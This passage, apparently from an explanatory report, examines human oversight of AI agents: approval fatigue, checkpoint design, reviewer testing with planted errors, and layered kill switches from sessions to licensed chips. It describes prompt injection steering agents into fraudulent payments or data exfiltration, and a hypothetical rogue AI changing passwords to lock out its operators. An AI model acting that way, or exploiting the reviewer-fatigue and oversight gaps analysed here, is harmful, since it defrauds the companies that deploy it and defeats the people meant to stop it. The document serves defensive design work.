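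Experienced users who interrupt more often are evidently still responding to what the agent does, so their reliance on it doesn't look like simple bias. Anthropic concludes that they have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. It argues that laws shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

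Other explanations fit the same figures. As the study acknowledges, experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings pushed newcomers towards approving each step. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by rejecting one, so has less need to interrupt it. People who were unhappy with the agent had probably left before their 750th session.

Users mostly interrupted for mundane reasons. In 32% of cases they wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users wanted to do the next step themselves. These interruptions look like competent steering, but the study did not measure how many dangerous actions got through under each style of supervision.

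Watching an agent closely also doesn't make its actions reversible. A developer who sees an agent spoil a file can usually restore the old version, but the wholesaler's clerk can't recall a payment once she sees it leave the account. Anthropic's findings may not carry over to other work because, as it points out, software is unusually easy to test and review before release.

The experienced users' habits may well be better than clicking "approve" all day when the work is reversible, but they would be a mistake for payments. They also depend on someone watching. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a reliable agent for that long.

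### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, expresses reviewer fatigue as a formula:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of reviews so far, C is the reviewer's capacity, and r(n) is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at that point. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to review C. After that, the chance falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches a floor of 20% at review C + 40.

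Suppose the clerk has a capacity of 25 and faces 100 requests, of which numbers 20, 40, 60 and 80 are dangerous.

| Position of the dangerous request | Calculation | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Within capacity | 1.0 |
| 40 | 1 − 0.02 × 15 | 0.7 |
| 60 | 1 − 0.02 × 35 | 0.3 |
| 80 | 1 − 0.02 × 55 = −0.1, so the floor applies | 0.2 |

On average she catches 2.2 of the four. Suppose a filter sends her only 25 requests but wrongly lets one of the dangerous actions go ahead without review. That is within her capacity, so she catches the other three, and the company is safer despite the filter's mistake. If the filter had missed two dangerous actions, she would have caught only two, and the company would have been slightly better off without it.

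Turan ran a larger version of this calculation on 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. An AI model scored each action for risk, and Turan varied the score above which an action went to the simulated reviewer. With a capacity of 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% at the best setting, which sent the reviewer 64% of the actions. With a capacity of 50, 39% got through under full review and 22% at the best setting.

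These results depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than fitted to data from people. If the reviewer never tired, full review would be safest. The model is useful for working out what happens if reviewers tire in roughly this way, but not for estimating how many requests a particular company's staff can handle.

The decline among Anthropic's testers is in the same direction, but they started from a much lower level. Suppose the clerk catches 17% of the first two dangerous requests and 5% of the last two. Without a filter, she catches 0.44 of the four on average. With the filter, she catches 17% of three, or 0.51. Because she misses most dangerous requests even when she is fresh, cutting the number of requests will achieve little unless the company also improves the review of those that remain.

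### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

The clerk in Turan's model would presumably be fresh by the next morning. Mitchell and colleagues describe a slower loss, in which "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent have fewer chances to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and learn about the task. After some months, they know the work less well and find it harder to recognise a bad proposal. Newcomers may never learn the work at all. A clerk who joined the wholesaler after the agent arrived might never have matched an invoice to an order.

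Mitchell and colleagues add that the agents may adapt to the decline. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would give the next reviewer even less to question. They suggest this feedback loop is possible but do not claim to have observed it.

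Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine leaves the user to evaluate its results, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing.

Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but note that a reviewer needs attention and knowledge to use a log, and that no interface can make up for a shift that is too long. They respond to the suggestion that well-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary by saying that nobody has demonstrated such agents. Companies also train agents partly on human preferences, so worn-out users would help define what counts as good behaviour.

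The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Some of the evidence concerns people who use AI rather than oversee it. One study, for example, found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Developers' accounts of losing concentration are more relevant but anecdotal. A better test would follow agent reviewers for several months and compare how well they do the underlying work without AI at the start and end.

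Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, adds evidence that the skill is worth keeping. When a session ran into trouble, users whom an AI model had rated as novices at the task reached a verified success 4% of the time, compared with 15% for those rated as experts. The rating took account of how well the user corrected the agent, so some of the link between expertise and success is built in. Still, if expertise helps people rescue failing work, losing it would lead to more failures.

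Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues similarly advise organisations to keep a proportion of decisions for humans. At the wholesaler, the clerk might process every tenth invoice from start to finish. This would reduce the savings from using the agent, but the clerk would still know what an ordinary invoice looks like.

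### Fewer requests, and weightier ones

The most direct way to reduce approval fatigue is to reserve checkpoints for actions that warrant them. IMDA recommends checkpoints for high-stakes and irreversible actions, unusual behaviour (such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work), and limits that users set.

In some settings, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would greatly reduce the reviewer's workload. In a February study, Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from its customers' agents appeared irreversible. If that rate held at a given company, a reviewer who had to review only irreversible actions would see eight requests for every thousand actions. But an AI model classified the actions from limited context, and nearly half of them came from software engineering.

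The wholesaler would gain much less. Its agent exists to make payments, all of which are hard to reverse, so the clerk would still get forty requests a day. The company would need a narrower rule, such as asking her only about new account numbers and sums far outside a supplier's usual range, and automatic limits would have to cover the rest.

The Chinese technology company Tencent grades permissions by risk in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. According to IMDA, the agent can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a particular command can last for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask again. This is a sensible protection against the broad standing rules that Claude Code's users wrote for themselves.

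An agent can also ask for help when it is unsure. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such questions are useful, but they can't replace a checkpoint, because an agent that has been fooled may not detect any reason to ask, as happened with the wholesaler's agent and the fraudster's invoice.

Someone has to decide which actions are risky, and sensible people may disagree. Turan had an AI model judge 125 actions as three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones, but a company that lets each reviewer decide by temperament will get inconsistent answers.

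Reid and colleagues propose a firm limit on each reviewer's workload. When requests exceed the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. This keeps a growing queue from pressuring reviewers to hurry. Agents can wait instead without becoming less careful.

### Approving plans and consequences

Another option is to have people approve an agent's plan instead of its individual actions. Anthropic found that in a typical Claude Code session, users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. People reviewing a plan are therefore judging matters they already have views about. IMDA suggests letting them edit the plan before the agent starts, which may be more productive than simply approving or rejecting it.

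Approving a plan mainly lets people catch bad intentions. "Pay this week's invoices" is a reasonable plan, but following it would have sent money to the fraudster's account. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research finding that experienced developers often treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do, but the agent may depart from it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) focuses on harm that builds up over several steps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can't spot the problem without knowing where the contents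 came from.

One study tested four ways of presenting approval requests on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
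| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the relevant facts. Organising those facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but that difference is uncertain. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The new presentation didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either presentation.

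Reviewers took about twice as long with the better presentations as with the short description, and they turned down slightly more harmless requests. For the clerk's forty requests a day, the extra time would come to about eleven minutes, which seems worthwhile if it prevents even one fraudulent payment a year.

Like the medical trials, this experiment contained far more errors than reviewers usually see at work. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session and approved it 86% of the time. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, but a company shouldn't expect to reproduce the 24% figure by copying the screen.

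The description of the consequence also has to come from a source other than the agent. Hossain and colleagues generated theirs from a separate record of the agent's actions and the sources of each file. With such a record, the clerk at the wholesaler might see a request that reads, "This payment goes to an account that the agent added this morning from an emailed invoice." She would no longer need to reconstruct the history herself, but she would depend on the record being right.

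The same record can support an automatic block. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitoring system stop actions without human help, the number of test runs in which one agent did something forbidden fell from 52 of 120 to 6. The blocking also stopped a few legitimate tasks from finishing. The researchers suggest letting the system handle clear cases and sending people those where it lacks evidence, which is a better use of reviewers' time than a long queue of routine approvals.

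### Written reasons, rotation and rest

For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers write a justification before they approve or reject. Because they would have to justify either decision, this doesn't make approval the easier choice.

The wording of the approval question matters a lot. If the clerk can write "looks fine", she will soon write it forty times a day. Having to record whom she called at the supplier and where she found the phone number forces her to either make the call or lie. Requiring specific written reasons could help, since Skitka's students made fewer errors when they expected to account for their performance. The effect may not last through hundreds of repetitions, so it makes sense to keep the requirement for rare and important actions.

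Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own view first, to avoid anchoring, or say what evidence would change their mind. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance in this way. If a company introduces these steps everywhere, its staff may look for ways around them, as Claude Code's users did.

Enforced breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks address tiredness more directly. They could counter the decline Anthropic measured within a session, but at best they return reviewers to their starting level, about 17% in that experiment. Rotation can also lose information. For example, a clerk who takes over at noon doesn't know that the agent changed a supplier's details at ten unless the system shows her.

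Mitchell and colleagues also advise companies not to let reviewers benefit from giving approval. If the clerk's bonus rises with the number of invoices paid on time, she loses money whenever she stops to check a suspicious one, and training and rest won't remove that incentive.

### Override rates, response times and planted errors

A company that has adopted some of these measures needs to know whether its reviewers are paying attention. IMDA recommends tracking the override rate, the share of an agent's proposed actions that reviewers reject or change. A low rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, but it may equally mean that the agent is good.

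| | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous actions among them | 10 | 100 |
| Dangerous actions rejected | 9 | 30 |
| Harmless actions rejected | 21 | 0 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Dangerous actions approved | 1 | 70 |

The override rate is the same in both cases, but the careless reviewer lets through seventy times as many dangerous actions. A falling override rate is no easier to interpret, because the agent may have improved or the reviewer may have given up.

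IMDA also recommends tracking how long reviewers take, since quick responses may indicate bias or fatigue. Speed is a useful warning sign but an unreliable measure of review quality. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers decided fastest and worst with the short description, but they were also faster with the consequence-based screen than with the full log, and their decisions were at least as good. It is more informative to check, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, whether people take longer when the agent's work becomes more complex.

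IMDA also suggests that companies look for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. This works if most reviewers are careful. If nearly everyone approves requests without reading them, the check will single out a reviewer who does read them.

A company can get around these problems by planting bad requests among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer rejects, because it knows in advance which requests should be rejected. Mitchell and colleagues call these test cases "canaries", and Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large test of this kind.

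Suppose the company plants 50 dangerous requests in each of the two made-up cases, and the careful reviewer catches 45 while the careless one catches 15. Their catch rates, 90% and 30%, now show how different they are. The company can also estimate how many real dangerous actions there were by dividing the number of real ones each reviewer caught by that reviewer's catch rate. The estimate is 9 ÷ 0.9, or 10, for the careful reviewer and 30 ÷ 0.3, or 100, for the careless one, who therefore let about 70 through.

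The estimate is rough because a reviewer who catches 15 of 50 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate between about 19% and 44%, so the number of dangerous actions could be between about 70 and 160. Even the low end would be alarming enough to act on. The calculation also assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, so a company that plants only crude errors will overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch.

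Reid and colleagues suggest making the tests more realistic by using cases from a company's own history. Someone first judges the cases with plenty of time and resources, and the company then measures how many of the bad ones reviewers catch under their normal workload. Placing test cases both early and late in a shift would also show how quickly reviewers tire, and the company could use that measured fatigue curve in place of the one Turan assumed.

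A planted payment must never go out, even if the clerk approves it. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text on the tester's screen changed, so approving the altered request did nothing. The tests should include harmless requests that look suspicious, because otherwise a clerk could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The tests probably also have to continue indefinitely, because reviewers may be more alert when they expect test cases. If so, a catch rate measured during a one-month trial would overstate how careful they are after it ends.

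Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data for performance reviews. Reviewers who fear for their jobs will put their effort into recognising the tests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a test case should get a break, a change of task or retraining. That seems right when one reviewer does much worse than the others, but if most of them miss the same planted payment, the request is probably at fault, and the company should redesign it or replace it with an automatic block.

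## What a kill switch for an AI agent stops, and how

If the clerk approves a payment she should have rejected, the company can still limit the damage by stopping the agent before it pays anyone else. But the agent has several parts: a model in a developer's data centre, a program that turns the model's output into actions, logins for the bank and the supplier database, and any jobs the agent has scheduled for later. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't shut them off.

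*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares AI kill switches with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants in hazardous conditions. Unlike a refinery, which stands on one site, the wholesaler's agent depends on several companies, each of which can stop only its own part.

### From one payment to the chips

The speeds below count from the moment someone gives the order, since noticing a problem and deciding what to do can take much longer.

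| What stops | Who controls it | How fast it acts | What can keep running | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | The company using the agent | At once, if the action hasn't gone through | The agent, which may try another way | Little |
| A session | The user or the company | Usually at the agent's next step | Other sessions and scheduled jobs | Unfinished work in that session |
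| An agent | The company or the agent platform | Seconds for new runs; a current run may need its own stop | Jobs and other agents it has started | All the agent's other tasks |
| Credentials and tools | The company and each outside service | At once, or when the current login expires | The agent's program, and requests already accepted | Anything that shares the login |
| A user account | The platform or model provider | Usually at the next request | Work already handed to other systems | All of that customer's agents |
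| A model's inference (running it to produce output) | Whoever runs the model | At the agent's next call to the model | Ordinary software and queued jobs | Every customer of that model |
| Servers | The cloud provider or data-centre owner | Seconds to minutes | Copies on other servers | Other programs on the same machines |
| Chips | Nobody yet; a licence issuer under some proposals | When the licence runs out | Chips without the control | Everything that runs on those chips |

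Broader stops are harder to evade but disrupt more people and agents that have done nothing wrong. MintMCP sells a gateway that sits between a company's agents and their tools. According to MintMCP's *Operational controls*, a single setting rejects every tool call in the organisation, and open sessions fail at their next request. The setting also blocks people who use the gateway, so an administrator would hesitate to use it against one misbehaving agent.

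The AI Kill Switch Act concerns the model developer's layers. It would require large developers to be able to stop inference, among other things, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the switch as a company disabling or throttling several technical processes.

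Cloud providers can suspend accounts or restrict a customer's access to chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 technical controls, rates this as ready for use, and providers already do it routinely. But a customer can move to a provider in another country, and a cloud provider can't control machines on the customer's own premises.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally shut down a rogue AI by cutting its electricity. Officials would first have to find the machines. On-site backup power could then keep those machines running, as it did at data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events. If companies refused to act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to seek a shutdown through the courts.

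### Why the payments may continue

Suppose the technician who sees the agent making repeated payments at two in the morning has the authority to act this time, and the developer cuts off the wholesaler's access to the model within seconds. The agent can then no longer plan anything new.

But the agent has already sent the bank 30 payments for release at six, and the bank doesn't need the model to release them. The agent has also scheduled a nightly job that copies account numbers from emailed invoices into the supplier file. The job is an ordinary script, so it will run as usual. At midnight the agent started a second agent, which uses another developer's model, to tell suppliers their money is on its way.

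The technician therefore has to cancel the payments at the bank, switch off the scheduled job and halt the second agent. She can do this only if she knows about them, so the company needs a record of everything the agent has started. She should call the bank first, because she may never recover the money. She can repair the supplier file and apologise for the emails tomorrow.

Some products have separate controls for stopping current work and preventing future work. ServiceNow, whose software runs office workflows, tells customers that a user can cancel a running workflow from a menu. If that fails, an administrator can end the underlying transaction or cancel stuck runs in a database table. Two other controls switch off the event that triggers the agent and prevent new runs. An administrator who used only those two might leave the current run going.

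### Ending a process and revoking credentials

To stop an agent, a company usually needs to end its process and revoke its credentials. Ending the process shuts down the program that runs the agent, and revoking the credentials cancels the permissions it uses to enter other systems.

If the technician ends the process but leaves the bank login valid, another copy of the agent or a fraudster who has stolen the login can still use it. Many companies run software that automatically restarts failed programs, which could bring the agent back within seconds. If she revokes the bank login but leaves the process running, the agent can't pay anyone but can still edit the supplier file and send emails.

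Revocation can also take effect late. Okta, a company that manages logins, has a manual kill switch for agents. An administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the server that issues its tokens, which are temporary passes to other systems. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing ones keep working until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too.

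Suppose a token lasts an hour and the agent sends a payment every two minutes. If the administrator disables all three components ten minutes after the agent received its token, and does nothing else, the agent can make 25 more payments before the token expires.

The problem grows when the agent uses several outside services. NHIMG, a trade site on the security of software identities, warns that revocation breaks down when each service manages its own tokens, because no single switch covers them all. The wholesaler could keep a list of every service its agent can enter and how to cancel each one's access. Compiling the list is dull work, but it is much easier to do before an emergency.

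If the technician revokes the agent's logins before ending its process, they can save its working memory for investigators without risking another payment. But if the agent was halfway through changing the supplier database, it can no longer finish or undo the change.

### What machine builders learned about stopping

Engineers face a similar choice with machines that can crush people. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires a stop that a person can trigger with a single action. The stop must override everything else the machine is doing, except protective functions such as releasing a trapped person, and stay in force until someone resets it by hand.

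According to Eaton, a maker of electrical equipment, EN 60204, the European version of the electrical standard IEC 60204-1, sets out three ways a machine can stop. The definitions in the second column below follow Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*, and the third column applies them to the wholesaler.

| Stop category | The machine | The wholesaler's agent |
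|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off immediately | The company ends the process and revokes all logins, whatever the agent is doing |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop under power, and then the power goes off | Separate software completes or cancels the current step, and then revokes the logins |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, and the power stays on | The agent pauses but keeps its logins |

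An earlier edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), allowed only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. A machine that still has power might move again, just as a paused agent with a valid bank login might make a payment. Category 2, which leaves the power on, suits a routine pause, such as waiting for the clerk to answer a question.

Category 1 is sometimes safer than category 0. ISO notes that some equipment may have to keep running during an emergency stop, such as a magnetic chuck, which uses a magnet to hold a piece of metal in place. If the magnet lost power while the metal was spinning, the stop could injure someone. The choice between the two categories therefore depends on an assessment of the particular machine, according to *Safety of machinery*, iTeh's summary of the current standard.

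The analogy with machines is imperfect because an agent, unlike a motor, might misunderstand an instruction to stop, especially if a fraudster's text has misled it. A category 1 stop is therefore safe only if software outside the agent carries it out. Asking the agent to tidy up before it loses access would give it more time to do damage.

Two other rules in the standard carry over well to AI agents. One is that the operator should not have to consider the consequences before pressing the button. The machine's designers consider them beforehand and make sure that stopping creates no new hazard. The technician who hesitates because a halt might ruin the payment run has to weigh that risk because nobody at the wholesaler planned for a safe stop.

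The other rule is that resetting the stop must not restart the machine, only allow a restart. The wholesaler breaks this rule if it lifts its block on the agent and forty held payments go out at once. Some of those payments may be the reason it stopped the agent.

ISO also forbids using an emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards. By the same reasoning, the wholesaler couldn't use its kill switch to justify dropping its checkpoint for new account numbers.

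### A safe state halfway through a database change

A safe state is a condition in which a halted system, and whatever depends on it, does no further harm. Stopping a saw is usually enough to make it safe, but a database that has stopped changing can still cause harm because other programs keep reading it.

Suppose an agent is adding country codes to the bank account numbers of 2,000 suppliers, and someone stops it after 1,200. The result depends on how the agent saves its work. Most business databases can group many edits into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent put all 2,000 edits into one transaction, the database discards the 1,200 edits when the connection drops, leaving the file as it was before the agent started.

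If the agent saved each supplier separately, the file now contains 1,200 numbers in the new format and 800 in the old one. Payment software that expects a single format may reject some payments or misread the numbers. A safe state here requires pausing the payment software until someone finishes the change or rolls it back.

Rolling back means restoring an earlier state. The crude way is to load last night's copy of the database, which also undoes a colleague's correction to an address this morning. A detailed log lets the company reverse only the agent's edits. The database or other software separate from the agent has to keep this log, for the same reason that the clerk needs an independent account of what the agent did.

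Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, recommends designing agents from the start so that their actions can be reversed. An agent can hold its changes for later confirmation, mark records as deleted without erasing them, or work on a disposable copy of the data. If the wholesaler's agent edited a copy, stopping it at supplier 1,200 would leave the real file untouched.

Rollback works only inside the database, so it can reverse the record of a payment while the money remains in the fraudster's account, leaving the books wrong as well as the bank balance. Staging still helps, because if the bank holds every payment for an hour, the wholesaler can cancel any of them during that hour, though its suppliers will receive their money slightly later.

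The company also has to keep working while the agent is off. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could disrupt everyday operations and that organisations need to plan for it. At the wholesaler, the fallback might be a clerk who pays urgent invoices through the bank's website. She needs her own login, a supplier file she can trust, and enough practice to remember how to make the payments. A company that has let all three lapse will be slower to use its kill switch.

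### Stopping by degrees

A graduated shutdown is a series of measures that range from slowing or restricting a system to switching it off fully. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or fully shut down a system. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu says the government's response should match the severity of the incident.

A company can also vary how much it stops. MuleSoft, a software business owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which can stop one request, a session, one agent or a whole customer account. MuleSoft argues that on most platforms the only option is to shut down the environment the agent runs in, which also takes every healthy agent there offline. Operators hesitate to do that on weak evidence, and small incidents become expensive while they wait.

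MuleSoft is promoting its own product, but the argument is sound. The technician can act on a suspicion if stopping the agent loses only a few seconds of work, but if it means a weekend of repairs, she will want proof first, and that proof may be a payment that has already gone missing.

Graduated measures can also go wrong. Suppose an agent makes 30 payments an hour, all of them to a fraudster. Slowing it to 10 an hour cuts the loss by two thirds, but the fraudster is still being paid. If staff must start with the mildest measure, the company keeps losing money until they reach one that stops the payments.

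A better rule is to choose the mildest measure that blocks the worst thing the agent could do. For the wholesaler, that usually means suspending payments and edits to account numbers but still letting the agent read files. Throttling makes more sense for an agent that is running up computing costs or sending too many harmless messages.

Some steps can happen without a person. Bahidika recommends *action budgets*, which cap an agent's spending, time or number of actions until someone renews its authority. A daily budget of $100,000 would pause the wholesaler's agent after eleven payments of $9,000, even though each payment is too small to need approval. Bahidika uses "kill switch" only for a stop that a person uses and calls an automatic halt a *circuit breaker*. A company may still want both connected to the same controls.

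MuleSoft advertises that a single "Restore" command returns an agent to the exact state it was in before the stop. This is convenient after a false alarm but could be dangerous after a real incident, because that state may include a fraudster's instructions. Restoring the agent also doesn't undo any changes it made elsewhere.

### What deployed agents offered

At the end of 2025, many products lacked the controls needed to stop an agent by degrees. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their index. Four agents that run autonomously had no documented stop option: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, a customer's only options were to stop all of its agents or withdraw the deployment.

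Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and didn't test the agents, so they may have missed some stops that exist and counted some that don't work. They also found that after giving a task to Browser Use's agent or Perplexity's Comet, users had little chance to step in before it finished.

Companies have since released more controls, but these also have gaps. MuleSoft advertises that its switch blocks an agent on every path through its system. According to the product's documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the switch blocks the agent's identity at the gateways through which the agent reaches AI models, and only where an administrator has applied the policy. The company using the switch must also register each agent and set up its identity correctly. A gateway the administrator forgot would remain open, and the bank would still release any payments it had already accepted.

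Notion's *Update agent status* describes a simpler control in its workplace software. An administrator can disable one agent, which stops its triggers from firing, and later turn it back on. That may be all a company needs for an agent that only edits documents in the same product.

### Models that nobody can recall, and agents with several owners

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's servers. If the wholesaler ran its agent with such a model on a computer in its own office, the agent would keep paying invoices even if the developer took down the download page.

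The other layers still work. The wholesaler can end the process, and the bank can cancel the login. This is enough if the wholesaler wants to stop its own agent, but it may not be if the person running the agent is the criminal, because then only outsiders want to stop it. They can block its accounts at each service it uses, or try to shut down the computer it runs on, which they would first have to find. A law that requires developers to keep a kill switch can't solve this by itself, because the developer no longer controls anything it could switch off.

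When several companies run an agent together, many parties hold a switch but none controls the whole agent. In HubSpot Breeze, an example from Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot runs the platform, and the customer configures the agent and decides when it runs. HubSpot may see only part of how customers use their agents, and the customer can't inspect the model.

If such an agent started sending customers false refund notices, OpenAI could cut off HubSpot, but that would also interrupt service for HubSpot's other customers. HubSpot could disable the agent if someone told it which one was at fault. The business that set up the agent would probably notice first, but it might have the fewest controls. The contract between these companies should specify whom the business can call and what they will switch off.

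Nearly all the agents in the index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Shutting down a model would therefore affect products whose users have never heard of the incident. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown in June showed how far the effects can spread when a developer can't limit a shutdown to the intended users.

### When people depend on the system

A stop can endanger people if a hospital or a power grid relies on the system. ISO's emergency-stop standard excludes machines if a stop would not reduce the risk, and some AI systems may belong in the same class. If a hospital's agent assigns patients to beds and calls the on-duty doctor about urgent test results, switching it off stops its mistakes, but doctors also stop getting those calls.

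A hospital agent's safe state might be to keep forwarding every test result but lose the power to rank results or move patients. Nurses would receive far too many messages, but a silent system wouldn't cause them to miss a critical one. For an agent that helps balance a power grid, the safe state might be to hold the last approved settings while engineers take over. Neither arrangement can last long, so both need trained people and a simpler system ready to replace the agent.

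These fallbacks also make broad stops less harmful. If a government orders a developer to halt a model because of an incident at a bank, a hospital that did nothing wrong may lose the same model. The developer could exempt hospitals, but then an agent with stolen hospital credentials might also escape the stop. A tested substitute would be safer for essential services than a permanent exemption, though the substitute costs money even in years when nobody needs it.

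### Chips that need a renewable licence

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes building a security module into each high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would check that the chip had approved, up-to-date software and, where required, a valid operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. If a required licence was missing or invalid, the module would block the chip.

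The chip stops by default unless someone renews its permission. CNAS mainly wanted to enforce export controls, for example by disabling smuggled chips, and thought the same mechanism could later support international agreements on AI.

Leading chips already have many of the necessary features, but CNAS found that they would need hardening against attackers with physical access to the chip. It estimated that the work would take leading firms 18 months to four years. Ansari cites a further four years before enough of the new chips would be in use, and lists hardware off-switches among the controls that still need research. He describes two designs. One spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip, each of which stops working when its allowance runs out. The other cuts an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance.

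Licensing would be a clumsy way to stop one agent. A chip with a 30-day licence might keep running for almost a month after the regulator decided not to renew it. A one-hour licence would act much faster, but an outage at the licence issuer could then halt data centres that the regulator had no reason to stop. Licensing also applies to the whole chip, so it would stop a hospital's records system on the same machine along with the wholesaler's agent. The proposal makes most sense for stopping a whole data centre, including one that runs a downloaded model, when its operator refuses other orders to stop.

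### The switch as a target

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the chipmaker NVIDIA objects that such a control would be "a gift to hackers". The company says its chips run CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems, and argues that a built-in switch would create a single point of failure. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

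An attacker who took over the licence system could threaten to disable thousands of machines at once. This risk is real, even though NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling chips that no government can turn off. Software has the same problem on a smaller scale, since anyone who steals an administrator's password for MintMCP's gateway could halt a whole company's agents.

One reply is to require several people or governments to authorise a broad stop. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes that the parties to an agreement jointly set and update a chip's rules through a cryptographically secure mechanism, so that no party could impose restrictions alone. Ansari compares a related idea, joint approval of large training runs, to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. He found no prototype, and nobody has settled what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

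Joint approval also slows an emergency stop. A sensible compromise is to let one person stop a single agent but require two to stop all the company's agents at once or to restart one. An attacker with one stolen password could then cause a nuisance but not a company-wide shutdown, and the technician could still stop an agent at night without waiting for a second person.

Another reply is to limit what each switch covers. CNAS would apply its licences mainly to specialised data-centre chips, which should exclude many of the scanners and other devices on NVIDIA's list. CNAS also rejects secret back doors, which answers NVIDIA's complaint about controls that work without the user's knowledge. NVIDIA's complaint about controls that the user can't override remains, because a licence that the user could override would be useless. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disabling is political,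 because many countries would refuse to let another government control the switch.

The objection is much weaker against a switch that the wholesaler uses on its own agent. The wholesaler can already halt its payments, and a thief who abused the switch would delay payment of some invoices, whereas a thief who controlled the agent could empty the account if there were no switch.

A switch must also be out of the agent's reach. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article against the AI Kill Switch Act, opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. This is a good reason to run the switch through a separate channel, with its own login and, ideally, its own network. The wholesaler's agent should not have permission to edit the list of people who can stop it.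 The company can also arrange for its bank to freeze outgoing payments after a phone call and a code word, which would work even if the agent had changed every office password.

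## Detecting, deciding and stopping in time

The bank can freeze the wholesaler's payments only if someone notices a problem and calls, so this switch depends on the same attention that often fails at checkpoints.

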